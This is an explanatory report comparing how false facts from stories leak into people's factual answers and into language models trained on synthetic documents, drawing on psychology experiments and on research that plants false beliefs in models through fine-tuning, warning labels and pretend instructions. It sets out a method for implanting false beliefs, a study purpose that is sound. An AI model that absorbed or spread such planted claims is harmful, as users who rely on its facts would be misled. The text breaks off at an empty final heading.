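# Comparing how far fiction leaks into people's factual answers and into those of language models

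## What does it mean for fiction to leak into factual answers?

People learn facts about the real world from novels, films and other stories, and some of what they learn is false. Since the 1990s psychologists have studied this by planting errors in short stories and then testing readers on general knowledge. In one story a character wants to cross "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean", though the largest is the Pacific. Readers finish the story, spend a few minutes on something else and then take a quiz that includes many questions unrelated to the story. When asked to name the world's largest ocean, some write "the Atlantic". Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, a theoretical account of how people remember fiction, cite this error as a case in which readers knew the story was made up and came to believe the falsehood anyway.

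Something similar happens with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to plant false facts in models, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of machine-written documents built around a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). In some runs, they put a warning at the top of every document that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models "believe something false". They then asked the trained model ordinary questions on the subject, without showing it the documents or the warning. The warning made little difference to the answers for all but the most blatantly false claims.

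From here on, leakage means stating as real-world fact something encountered only in content marked as fictional, hypothetical or false. The lure is the specific wrong answer planted in the text, such as "the Atlantic" or "450°F". It is not leakage if a reader names the Atlantic because they were asked what the character believed, or because they had the oceans mixed up before reading. People can leak a claim even when they remember where they read it. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), the study that set the pattern for this research, found that readers were aware of drawing on the stories, yet the stories also made them more inclined to think they had known the "facts" all along.

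### The three versions of each story fact

A reader who names the Atlantic as the world's largest ocean may not have learned the error from the story, because many people who never read it would give the same answer. To separate misconceptions readers already had from those they picked up from the story, experimenters write each fact in three versions. In the accurate version, a character wants to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. The misleading version replaces the Pacific with the Atlantic, and the neutral version mentions the world's largest ocean without naming it. The experimenters rotate the versions so that each reader sees some facts in each form and every fact appears equally often in all three across the group. Without this rotation, one version could end up with harder questions, and the extra errors could be mistaken for an effect of the story.

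The neutral version shows how often people produce the lure when they haven't just read it. It keeps the character, the plot and the mention of a largest ocean, and leaves out only the ocean's name. A group that read no story would make a weaker comparison, since a story about a sea voyage might bring the Atlantic to mind even without naming it.

The accurate version tests whether readers also learn true facts from fiction. Marsh and Roediger's stories did help people to produce correct answers as well as incorrect ones. Someone who ignored everything in a novel would avoid the Atlantic error but miss the chance to learn about the Pacific, so it is not obvious that a perfect reader would take nothing from fiction. Ignorance does not fully explain why people repeat story errors, though. Fazio and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, found that people did so even on questions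 they had earlier answered correctly.

Experiments on models need a neutral condition just as much. Slocum and colleagues compared each model with the same model before it was trained on the documents, and for some claims about events after its original training data ended, the earlier model already favored the lure. The researchers had picked newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and because these events were surprising, the false version in which they never happened looked more plausible. Counting those answers as leakage would attribute to the documents errors that arose because the model's original training data ended before the events.

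Even so, an untrained model is more like a person who has read no story than one who has read the neutral story. A closer counterpart to the reader of the neutral story would be a model trained on the same number of documents about cakes, none of which gives an oven temperature.

### How a model takes in a document

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and is the source of most of what the model can later state about the world. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Once it ends, the model no longer has access to those texts, and whatever it retains from them is in its weights.

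During in-context reading, the text is in the prompt when the model answers, and the model's weights don't change. If the prompt contains the ocean story and a question about oceans, the model has both the lure and the evidence that the lure comes from a story. A model fine-tuned on the story has only what it retained from training, which may not include the fact that the text was a story.

The cake example uses a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers first write a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, including supporting background and consequences. A second model then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), generates specific ideas for each kind, and writes and revises the documents. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 word fragments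 each. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages, because without them the trained model tended to mention the planted claim in unrelated conversations. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has made public. In the runs with warnings, the documents supported the false claim as before, but with a disclaimer above the text.

The dose is how many times the lure appears and in how many different texts. A reader of the ocean story may encounter the lure in only one sentence, while the model is trained on tens of thousands of documents that contain it, many of which present the claim in a new way. Any comparison of the two rates has to account for this difference.

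Synthetic documents are no longer used only in experiments. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses them to shape its models' conduct. Some of the documents are openly fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The researchers suggest that documents teach knowledge better than example conversations do because models learned most of their facts from documents, and mainly learned from conversations how to use those facts. Their tests of the stories concern conduct, which is not leakage in the sense used here. But the developers want the good behaviour to carry over from the stories, and presumably do not want the model to conclude that the characters and events are real. Anyone who trains a model on fiction therefore has reason to ask how much of the story the model comes to treat as fact.

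### Fiction, supposition and falsehood

A frame is anything that shows a reader or a model how to interpret a text. Three kinds of frame matter here, and they differ in what they imply about whether the text is true.

A fiction label, such as the word "novel" on a cover, implies very little about whether any particular sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives reasons not to equate fiction with falsehood. A physics textbook with mistakes in it is not a work of fiction, and a historical novel would still be a novel if the scenes its author invented turned out to match real events exactly. The entry also notes that historical novels depend on being more or less right about much of their setting. Gander and colleagues call information fictional when it is "decoupled" from the real world, meaning that nobody intends it to be checked against the facts.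 They add that one work can mix fictional and factual elements, even within the traits of a single character. So a reader who trusts the geography in a realistic novel is following a sensible rule, and the planted error misleads readers who follow it.

A hypothetical is a claim that the reader is meant to reason from for a while without accepting it. The wording may strongly hint that the claim is false, as in "Suppose that the Atlantic were the largest ocean," or leave open whether it is true, as in "Suppose that the keys are in the car." Neither wording gives the reader a reason to believe the claim. Gander and colleagues class counterfactual thoughts as being about what is possible, and separate them from both fiction and false information.

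A false label is a frame that explicitly marks content as untrue. Gander and colleagues leave lies and fake news out of their account of fictional memory because false information, unlike fiction, makes incorrect claims about the real world. A reader who has been told that a claim is false, and has no other evidence for it, clearly should not later give it as a fact.

The warnings in Slocum and colleagues' experiments label documents as false. The longer of the two main versions also identifies which parts of the document are wrong. Another variant gives the document's source the storybook name "Makebelievistan" but still says the document is fake. A further variant is harder to classify because it also invites make-believe. The researchers gave the model a set of facts, stated that they were false, and instructed it to pretend in conversation that they were true. Many philosophers take fiction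 to be something close to make-believe. In Kendall Walton's influential theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a work of fiction is a prop in a game in which readers imagine that its content is true. The instruction to pretend may therefore have more in common with a novel than the plain warnings do.

It is therefore risky to treat the ocean error and the cake error as the same mistake. The story's reader had to work out unaided which details were true of the real world, while the model's training documents were labelled false. If people and models leaked at the same rate, the model would have done worse, because it had the clearer cue. Some human experiments come closer to using a false label. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned readers that the stories contained errors, but the warning did not reduce readers' reliance on those errors.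 Still, a general warning that a story contains errors is weaker than a statement that a particular claim is false.

### Two working measures

To compare people with models, we need one measure of how much fiction leaks into factual answers and another of how much the frame helps. This report uses the two working measures below, which are not established standards in psychology or machine learning.

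Net leakage = rate of lure answers after exposure − rate of lure answers in the neutral condition

Frame discount = 1 − (net leakage with the frame ÷ net leakage without it)

In an invented example, 5% of people answer "the Atlantic" after a neutral text, 45% after a misleading text with no label, and 35% after the same misleading text with a fiction label. Subtracting the neutral 5% gives a net leakage of 40 points without the label and 30 points with it. The frame discount is therefore 1 − 30/40, or 25%.

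A discount of 100% would mean that the frame removed all the leakage, and a discount of zero would mean that it had no effect. The discount is negative if the frame increases leakage. When there was little leakage to begin with, the discount is unreliable, because a point or two of noise can change it a lot. It should be reported alongside net leakage, because a frame that cuts leakage from 80 points to 40 has the same discount as one that cuts it from 4 to 2, though only the first leaves a serious problem.

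The accurate, misleading and neutral versions are enough to calculate net leakage but not a frame discount, because everyone in such an experiment reads the claims inside a story. To calculate the discount, experimenters would also need a group who read the same claims with nothing to mark them as fiction, and a neutral condition for that group. This comparison is easier to make with models, since researchers can train one copy of a model on documents with a warning and another on the same documents without it.

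People also let fiction leak into their factual answers, so what rate of leakage would be unusual in a language model? A model that repeats a planted claim after training on fiction might be doing roughly what a human reader does, or something much worse, and the raw percentage does not show which. But a student who reads one story and a model trained on 40,000 documents under a warning differ in how much they read, how the text was framed and how they took it in. Once these differences are large enough, the student's error rate is no guide to what the model ought to do.

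## How often do people repeat false facts they have read in stories?

Students who read a realistic story typically repeat about a third of its false facts on a general knowledge quiz soon afterwards. When the story leaves those facts out, students give the same wrong answers about 5% of the time, so the net leakage is roughly 30 percentage points. Other experiments have found net leakage from about zero to about 50 points, depending on who narrates the story, what kind of claim is false, what readers do while they read and what kind of test they take.

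### The standard experiment

In a 2003 study, Marsh and colleagues found that readers repeated false information from stories when answering questions about both obscure and better-known facts. Other psychologists have since reused their stories, often with small changes, so later results are fairly easy to compare.

One group used two of the stories, "The Doctor Game" and "Ocean Voyage", to test whether readers trust some narrators more than others. Their three experiments (hereafter "the narrator experiments") also show the basic effect clearly. In the first, 72 undergraduates read both stories, each containing four accurate, four misleading and four neutral facts. After each story, the students spent five minutes putting digits or letters in order, so that the text was no longer fresh in their minds. They then took a quiz on which they were told to leave a question blank rather than guess.

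| Version of the fact in the story | Students gave the lure | Students gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 36.5% | 21.2% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| Accurate | 3.5% | 51.4% |

Net leakage was about 32 points. Each student had read eight misleading facts and repeated, on average, about three of them.

The students also learned true facts from the stories. Correct answers were 21 points higher after the accurate version than after the neutral one. This gain was smaller than the 32 points for false facts, but there was less room for improvement because about 31% of answers were correct even without help from the story. As a share of the room available, the gains were about 30% for true facts and 33% for false ones, so readers seem to have learned both at about the same rate.

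Each student read one story with a reliable narrator and one with an unreliable narrator. In the doctor story, the reliable narrator was a studious medical student with an excellent memory, and the unreliable one had barely paid attention in school. Students repeated 40.6% of the reliable narrators' errors and 32.3% of the unreliable narrators'. The gap was 14 points for the doctor story and 3 for the sea story. The experimenters suspected that they had varied different things in the two stories, since the doctor story's unreliable narrator lacked expertise, while the one at sea was merely an oddball.

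The second experiment focused on the narrator's expertise. 52 new students read a single story told by a woman named Wanda, with a full-page introduction that asked them to think about her as a storyteller. Half the students read about a Wanda with an excellent memory, and the other half about an absent-minded Wanda who tended to leave out details or invent them. Students repeated 53.4% of the errors when Wanda had an excellent memory and 39.4% when she was absent-minded. They also gave the correct answer more often after reading an error from the absent-minded Wanda (25.1%, against 13.2%), which suggests that some of them fell back on what they already knew.

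Describing Wanda as forgetful is a kind of frame, since it gives readers a reason to doubt the facts that follow. Compared with describing her as an expert, it produced a frame discount of about 27%, and the same calculation for the first experiment gives 23%. Both figures are rough because they use one baseline for both narrators. The second experiment also had no neutral version, so its baseline is the 2.2% rate at which students gave lure answers after reading accurate facts. Still, readers who knew that the narrator made things up repeated nearly two in five of her errors.

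In the third experiment, 105 students read Wanda's story on a screen, one line at a time and without being able to go back, and then judged statements true or false as fast as they could without losing accuracy. They accepted 64% of the false statements from the story (71% with the expert Wanda and 58% with the forgetful one) and 42% of false statements that were new to them. Both rates are much higher than on an open quiz because it is easier to recognize an answer from the story than to produce it, and many people will accept a plausible falsehood they have never seen before. The 22-point difference is less reliable than the 32-point difference in the first experiment because it compares false statements on different subjects, and the new ones may have been harder or easier to believe.

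### False claims about everyday life

Other experiments have tested claims that could affect how people live. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) put assertions such as "mental illness is contagious" into fictional stories and found that readers came to accept them.

In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) adapted one of those narratives, a 19-page story about a kidnapping in which the characters discuss 16 real-world topics. In one version, a character says that Americans brush their teeth too much, cites a newspaper article and compares hard brushing to rubbing sandpaper on the gums. In the other, the article recommends more brushing. Most readers would have known the truth beforehand. When 30 students saw the true and false claims side by side, they chose the true one about 92% of the time.

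Twenty-eight students read the story, worked on puzzles for seven and a half minutes and then judged whether statements were true in everyday life. They got 29.4% of the judgments wrong on topics where the story had been inaccurate and 14.5% wrong where it had been accurate. Another 28 students, who read a detective story that mentioned none of the topics, also got 14.5% wrong. Net leakage was therefore about 15 points, less than half the figure for trivia on an open quiz.

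A wrong judgment here could mean accepting a false statement or rejecting a true one. Accepting a false statement is closer to giving the lure on a quiz. The rate of those errors alone rose about 13 points, from 14.9% after the detective story to 27.6% after the inaccurate version.

The characters in this story give reasons for their claims, whereas the narrator stories only mentioned an ocean in passing. For a later experiment, Rapp and colleagues cut those reasons and left only the claims. Students who simply read the shorter story got 19.5% wrong after inaccurate claims and 9.4% wrong after accurate ones, a difference of about 10 points. The researchers had also reworded the test statements, so the missing reasons may not fully explain why the difference was smaller than with the full story. How much they explain matters for language models, because the synthetic documents that researchers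 use to train them contain a lot of supporting detail.

Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) repeated the work of Prentice and colleagues and again found that fiction changed beliefs, though they described the results of their replications as mixed. Salovich, Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world*, wrote short stories in which people discuss true or false claims, such as that aerobic exercise strengthens or weakens the heart. They first measured how often American adults could tell the true claims from the false ones, using online samples, including one matched to the US census. They then confirmed that reading the stories influenced people's judgments of the claims.

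### Does it help to know the right answer?

In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, readers answered questions two weeks before reading stories that contained errors, then answered the same questions afterward. They repeated errors from the stories even where they had first given the right answer with the highest level of confidence. The effect was just as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not.

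The first narrator experiment gave a similar result, although nobody tested those students in advance. Compared with the neutral version, the misleading version lowered correct answers from 30.6% to 21.2%, so students lost about three in ten of their correct answers. The rest of the increase in lure answers must have come from questions that students would otherwise have left blank or got wrong in some other way, and about a third of those turned into lures. Most of the leaked answers came from these questions because there were more of them, but knowing the answer made students only slightly less likely to give the lure.

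In an experiment described in The Conversation, participants took an online quiz and rated their confidence. Two weeks later, they read two stories after being warned that the stories might contain false information. In one story, a character mentions in passing that the Indian Ocean is the world's largest. Participants did worse on the quiz after reading the stories than they had the first time.

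An error's plausibility seems to matter more than whether the reader knows the right answer. Hinze and colleagues (2014) found that readers often repeated a story's claim that Lee Oswald assassinated Abraham Lincoln, but were less likely to repeat the claim that Andrew Johnson did. *Facts from Fiction*, a master's thesis (Houts, 2021), compared small lies, such as that Saturn is the biggest planet, with big lies, such as that Pluto is. The 128 students in the analysis read 18 short stories and answered 108 questions, giving the small lies as answers significantly more often than the big ones. Perhaps readers can reject a wild claim on general grounds, without recalling the right answer, but accept a plausible one unless they stop to check it.

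That would also help reconcile the findings on prior knowledge with the lower rate for everyday beliefs. The students in Rapp and colleagues' experiments had many reasons to think brushing their teeth was good for them, whereas someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean may know nothing else that would make the Atlantic sound wrong. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments also used different tests.

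### Checking the story while reading it

The warning in *Learning errors from fiction* did not make people read carefully enough to avoid the errors, even when they may have known better. In a second experiment, Marsh and Fazio warned everyone and wrote some of the stories at a sixth-grade rather than a twelfth-grade level. Readers repeated just as many errors from the easier stories, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes. In a separate study, people repeated more of the errors when researchers slowed down the presentation of the stories.

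Only a more demanding task reduced the effect. When Marsh and Fazio had readers press a key every time they detected an error, the readers repeated fewer errors. They still went on to repeat about 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the experiments for a blog on the psychology of fiction.

Rapp and colleagues got a larger reduction by having 28 students fact-check and correct the kidnapping story. On average, the students edited about four of the eight inaccurate claims. Afterwards, they got 18.5% of judgments wrong on topics where the story had been inaccurate, compared with 29.4% among the earlier students who had only read it. They got 26.4% wrong for the claims they had not edited and 10.7% wrong for the claims they had.

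It's hard to tell from the last comparison alone whether editing helped, because students presumably catch more errors when they are sure of the truth, and they would do better on those topics anyway. Rapp and colleagues' next experiment is more persuasive because they randomly assigned 96 students to read the story, fact-check it or highlight its errors without changing them. On topics where the story had been inaccurate, the readers got 19.5% wrong, the highlighters 12.5% and the fact-checkers 8.6%. The highlighters and fact-checkers did about as well on those topics as on the ones where the story had been accurate.

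Highlighting errors worked nearly as well as correcting them, so readers may not need to write down the right answer. The benefit comes from deciding that a particular claim is wrong. Students in both groups who failed to mark an error were about as likely to be misled by it as students who had no task, so it is unlikely that the instructions worked simply by making students generally suspicious. General caution can sometimes help, though. Salovich and Rapp (2020) found that stories influenced people less when they were asked beforehand to reflect on their own susceptibility to inaccurate information.

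### Changing the label, the setting or the source

All these readers knew they were reading fiction, so we can't tell from the results how much that knowledge protected them. Strange and Leung (1999) presented the same narrative as either news or fiction, and it was equally persuasive either way. If answers to factual questions follow the same pattern, labeling a story as fiction has almost no effect on how often readers repeat its false facts. But the experiment measured only whether the narrative changed readers' views of an issue, not whether they learned false facts from it.

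In three studies reported in *Amazing but true*, people preferred stories presented as non-fiction. Yet the label may have little influence on how people read. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) told readers that a short story was based on either true or fictional events, and found no difference in reading behavior among 1,742 online participants. Neither paper tested leakage, but together with Strange and Leung's result they make it plausible that readers could notice a fiction label and still absorb the facts as usual.

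An obviously unreal setting has more effect. In two experiments reported in *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) placed true, false or neutral information in realistic and unrealistic stories. Readers used the false information less when it came from the unrealistic stories. A fantasy or science fiction setting may help readers keep what they learn from the story separate from what they know about the world. In the undergraduate thesis *Witches, Warlocks, and...Fulgurites?*, Vaisarova (2014) also found signs that fantasy partly protects readers. Some of the protection seemed to come after readers had recalled an answer, when they judged it by the kind of story it came from.

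These findings fit an older conclusion by Gerrig and Prentice that readers form hybrid representations, in which story facts are only partly merged with real-world knowledge. In the first of two experiments in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, fictional facts affected readers' judgments about the real world. In the second, readers still kept the fictional information partly separate from the rest of their knowledge. Fantastical elements such as dragons might strengthen this separation, whereas the word "fiction" on the cover adds little to what readers can already tell from the text.

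Henkel and Mattson (2011) had people read obscure facts from a book or website labeled reliable or unreliable. People were more likely to believe the facts when they thought the source was reliable. The texts were not fiction, but the result agrees with the narrator experiments, in which readers repeated fewer errors from a narrator they had reason to distrust.

Houts tried to produce the same distrust less directly. Before the critical fact, each story made two other statements, either both true or both absurd (the Pilgrims arrived on the *Titanic*, for instance). The absurd statements did not significantly change how often students gave the lure. But when the critical fact was true, students were almost 10 points less likely to answer correctly if the earlier statements had been absurd.

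This is nearly the reverse of the narrator experiments, where an unreliable narrator reduced false answers but did not affect the learning of true facts. The difference might come from the method, since Wanda's readers were told at length about her bad memory, while Houts's readers had to infer the narrator's unreliability from a couple of errors. It might also be chance, since the analysis had 128 students and Houts had calculated that about 180 were needed for a good chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The safest conclusion is that distrust of the narrator sometimes modestly reduces leakage.

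### Telling people that a claim is false

Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, went further than a general warning and drew readers' attention to potential errors in the text. This made people more likely to use the errors later. Rapp and colleagues think that highlighting a phrase, for example with a colored font, does not make readers retrieve the right answer and may just make the phrase easier to remember.

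Flagging a phrase as a possible error is different from explaining that it is false. Research on fake news provides better evidence on false labels, because experimenters have an ethical duty to correct what they told people. In May 2020, Greene and Murphy recruited readers of an Irish news website for a study of invented stories about COVID-19. One story claimed that Harvard researchers had found that chilli peppers slow the virus's replication. Each of the 4,228 participants saw four true stories and two of the four fake ones. Some first saw a poster warning them that not all news is accurate, which had no effect on any outcome. At the end, the researchers debriefed everyone in detail about the fake stories.

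Greene and Murphy (2023) report in *Debriefing works* that 1,547 of the participants returned a week later. They had fewer false memories of the fake stories than in the first session and believed the stories less. They were also less easily fooled by fake stories they had not seen before. Small effects on their plans, such as whether to download a contact-tracing app, had disappeared.

The researchers debriefed every group because they did not want to leave people misinformed during a pandemic, so some of the decline might have happened without the debriefing. The people who chose to come back may also have been more attentive than those who didn't. Even so, the contrast with the poster is large, and Greene and Murphy note that earlier research also suggests a debriefing usually has to address the particular falsehood to be effective. But in research on eyewitnesses, misinformation often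 still distorts people's memories after the experimenters have retracted it, a result known as the continued influence effect.

This debriefing is the nearest human case to giving a model a document with a warning that identifies its false parts. However, the participants read the fake stories first and learned the truth afterwards, whereas Slocum and colleagues put their warnings above the text. The participants could also think about why the researchers had deceived them. In a fair human counterpart, researchers would print the correction at the top of a story and test readers on the specific claim.

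It is even harder to get a rate of leakage from research on hypotheticals. When people explain why a supposed outcome might come about, they tend to judge it more likely afterwards, even though they know it was only a supposition. Working through the reasons seems to cause this change. But a person could come to think an outcome somewhat more likely without ever stating it as a fact, so there is no obvious way to express the change in points of net leakage.

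### Repetition, delay and age

Most of these experiments showed readers each error only once and tested them within minutes. The effect gets stronger with repetition. Marsh and colleagues found that people who read the stories more than once were more likely to use the information in them. This is the only evidence here on how the amount of exposure affects people, and it covers a handful of readings at most.

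The errors do not reliably fade with time. Marsh and colleagues tested people again after a week and found that the stories' effects were strongest for questions that had also appeared in the first session. Giving the story's false answer the first time may have been a form of practice. Appel and Richter (2007), who studied beliefs rather than trivia, found that false claims in a fictional narrative became more persuasive over two weeks, a pattern psychologists call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember a claim longer than they remember their reasons for doubting it. If so, a test given a few minutes after the story may overstate how well a fiction label protects people in the long run.

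People other than students also repeat false facts from stories. Marsh and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in 2005 with healthy older adults and with people who had very mild or mild Alzheimer's disease. The older adults picked up errors from the stories, and prior exposure to well-known facts helped every group to answer correctly, including the people with dementia. Fazio and Marsh (2008) found that older children learned more false facts from stories than younger children. Children who are better at learning from stories may learn more of everything in them, including the mistakes, so leakage may not be simply a failure of judgment that people grow out of.

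### The human baseline as a range

The table below gives net leakage for the narrator experiments and for those of Rapp and colleagues. Some experiments had no neutral version, so their rows use the accurate version or an unrelated text instead. This substitution probably makes little difference where the same facts are involved. In the first narrator experiment, students gave the lure about as rarely after the accurate version as after the neutral one, and in Rapp and colleagues' first experiment, error rates were almost identical after the accurate story and the unrelated one. The comparison with unrelated false statements in the third narrator experiment is the weakest.

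Among people who only read the stories, leakage ranged from 10 to 51 points. In the best cases, there was almost none among people who checked the text for errors. Rates are higher on true-or-false tests than on open quizzes, but subtracting the baseline removes much of the difference. Anyone comparing a model with people should therefore choose the human experiment whose text, instructions and test are closest to the model's, and say which one they used.

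| Experiment | Readers and test | Rate after misleading text | Baseline | Net leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator experiment 1 | Both narrators, open quiz | 36.5% | 4.6% (neutral) | 32 |
| Narrator experiment 1 | Reliable narrator, open quiz | 40.6% | 4.6% (neutral, both narrators) | 36 |
| Narrator experiment 1 | Unreliable narrator, open quiz | 32.3% | 4.6% (neutral, both narrators) | 28 |
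| Narrator experiment 2 | Expert narrator, open quiz | 53.4% | 2.2% (accurate, both narrators) | 51 |
| Narrator experiment 2 | Forgetful narrator, open quiz | 39.4% | 2.2% (accurate, both narrators) | 37 |
| Narrator experiment 3 | Expert narrator, true or false | 70.9% | 41.9% (other false statements) | 29 |
| Narrator experiment 3 | Forgetful narrator, true or false | 57.6% | 41.9% (other false statements) | 16 |
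| Rapp and colleagues, original story | Reading only, true or false | 29.4% | 14.5% (unrelated story) | 15 |
| Rapp and colleagues, original story | Fact-checking, true or false | 18.5% | 14.5% (unrelated story) | 4 |
| Rapp and colleagues, arguments removed | Reading only, true or false | 19.5% | 9.4% (accurate) | 10 |
| Rapp and colleagues, arguments removed | Highlighting errors, true or false | 12.5% | 12.5% (accurate) | 0 |
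| Rapp and colleagues, arguments removed | Fact-checking, true or false | 8.6% | 10.2% (accurate) | −2 |

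## How often do models assert claims from documents marked as false?

Models trained on documents labeled as false usually assert the claims in them about as readily as if the documents had no label. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, warnings reduced false answers only for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. An instruction to pretend that the claims were true worked much better, and in one version the model did not assert them at all once the instruction was removed. The paper gives most of these results in charts, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its exact size.

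### Training without a warning

The researchers chose 24 claims and planted each in its own copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Nine are egregious, meaning they contradict basic scientific or historical knowledge. These include the cake claim, because its full version also has professional bakers using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Five are subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other ten concern news events. Five of those events happened before the model's training data ended, so the data may have included the true version (the golfer Dustin Johnson joined the LIV tour in 2022, but in the documents he turns it down). The other five happened later, so the training data contained nothing to contradict the false account.

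The researchers scored each model by asking it open questions on the subject. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, was given descriptions of the true and false accounts and judged which one each answer fit. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers and, for the latest events, also refusals, which made up about 20% of the trained models' answers and 50% of the untrained model's. A score of 80% therefore means 80% of the answers that clearly fit one account. In the human experiments, by contrast, the total included students who left a question blank.

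Without a warning, the trained models gave the false answer to most open questions. Scores were near their maximum in a comparison of models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The models often accepted even egregious claims. For example, one model was trained on 40,000 documents about an invented habit, in which programmers routinely write an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip a section of code. It endorsed this claim 80% of the time.

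These documents already had a minimal frame. Each began with a short, meaningless tag that the model saw but was not trained to predict. Like the ordinary web pages in the training mix, the tag was meant to stop the models from mentioning the planted claim in unrelated conversations. With the tag, they did this much less often, but they still gave the false answer when asked about the subject directly. Apparently, a model can learn to bring up a claim mainly when a tag is present and still treat the claim as true when the tag is missing.

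Models can absorb claims that don't contradict anything. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models memorize and learn, contains documents about invented events, with matching questions. Training on the documents alone made models better at predicting the answers to those questions, while training on ordinary web text did not. Training on the documents did not improve predictions on real trivia questions, and some of the stronger models got slightly worse. The experiment confirms that models pick up made-up details from documents without practicing on the questions, although answering a question about an invented event is not leakage. Larger models also did better than chance on multiple-choice questions about the invented events before seeing the documents, so even tests of made-up facts need a baseline from before training.

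### Adding a warning

Slocum and colleagues tried the one-sentence warning, the longer one that identifies the false parts, and the "Makebelievistan" label, which they meant to be harder to overlook.

They also turned the documents into conversations between a user and an assistant, in case models were less likely to accept claims from chats than from articles. They put the warning at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's reply.

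| Frame during training | Format | Effect on egregious claims | Effect on more plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence warning | Documents | Fewer false answers | Little or none |
| Warning that identifies the false parts | Documents | Fewer false answers | Little or none |
| "Makebelievistan" | Documents | Fewer false answers | Little or none |
| Warning in the user's question | Chats | Fewer false answers | None |
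| Warning in the assistant's reply | Chats | Slightly smaller reduction | None |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | No false belief | Partial reduction |
| Instruction to pretend | Chats | No false belief | No false belief |

For the plausible claims, then, explicitly labeling the documents as false barely reduced how often the models asserted them. Yet when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the disclaimer and recognized that the content was false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't use this ability during training or use it and absorb the claims anyway, but their results don't show which.

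Explaining to models how synthetic documents can change what models believe did not reduce their false answers either. In one test, the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post on the subject before planting the claims. In another, they pasted the post into the prompt of a model that had already learned a false claim. General warnings also failed to protect human readers, but the specific warnings that work better with people did not protect the models either.

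One reason not to conclude that warnings have no effect on what a model learns is that the documents without a warning already looked fake. When the researchers asked the original Llama model to rate how artificial the documents seemed, it rated those without a warning as highly synthetic on most subjects, often nearly as synthetic as those with an explicit warning. The experiment may therefore have compared documents with one obvious sign of fakery to documents with two. A warning might have more effect on text that could pass for a real newspaper article.

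The other reason is the amount of training. Slocum and colleagues used several times as many documents as they needed to plant a plausible claim. If a warning halved the effect of each document, 40,000 documents could still bring the false answers close to 100%, and the warning would appear useless. Egregious claims are harder to plant, so the same weakening would be visible there, which matches what the researchers found. They could test this explanation by repeating the comparison with a few hundred or a few thousand documents. If the warning made a difference with fewer documents, it would be wrong to say that the models had disregarded it.

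This wouldn't make the warnings any more useful to a developer who trains on the full set, but it would change the explanation. Instead of ignoring the labels, the model would be giving labeled text less weight, but the reduction would be too small to offset so much repetition.

### Telling the model to pretend

In the most effective version, the researchers put the instruction to pretend and the whole false account in the system prompt of each training conversation. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave. When the researchers removed the system prompt for the test, the model no longer asserted the claims, including the plausible ones. The frame discount was therefore close to 100%.

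The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document. It kept the model from accepting egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on a test in which the model is given both accounts and picks the more likely one. But it did not fully prevent the model from accepting plausible claims.

Slocum and colleagues think the training mainly changes a role-playing persona. A chat model has learned to answer truthfully as an assistant, but it can also play characters who say false things. If it is playing a character during training, the changes to its weights may mostly affect how it plays that character, so it would answer as before when it returns to being an ordinary assistant.

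The other experiments rule out some simpler explanations. The result can't be due only to chats being a poor way to plant facts, because models still asserted the plausible claims when the chats contained warnings. The frame's absence at the test isn't enough to explain it either, because the researchers left out the ordinary warnings there too. But the successful version told the model to pretend, stated the false account in full and put both in the system prompt, where chat models usually get instructions that apply to only one conversation. Any of these features could have mattered.

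Stating the false account in the system prompt suggests a competing explanation that doesn't involve a persona. Slocum and colleagues found that an untrained model told to pretend already gives the false answers to open and multiple-choice questions. If the system prompt leads the model to produce the replies it is being trained on, there are few prediction errors to correct, so training changes the weights little. Documents would leave more to learn, since each contains hundreds of words of detail that the model couldn't predict from a summary at the top.

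Three further experiments would help to separate these explanations.

| Control | If a role-playing persona absorbs the claim | If the prompt leaves little to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Train with the same facts in the system prompt, presented as true | The model asserts the claim later | It mostly does not |
| Train with an instruction to pretend that leaves out the facts | It mostly does not assert the claim later | It does |
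| After the original training, tell the model to pretend again, without giving it the facts | It comes up with the false details | It does not |

The last control is the most informative. Its prompt tells the model only to pretend and leaves out the false account, so a model that then sets the oven to 450°F must have learned the temperature during training. Restoring the original system prompt would prove little, because even an untrained model repeats the false account when the prompt contains it.

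### Putting the frame back

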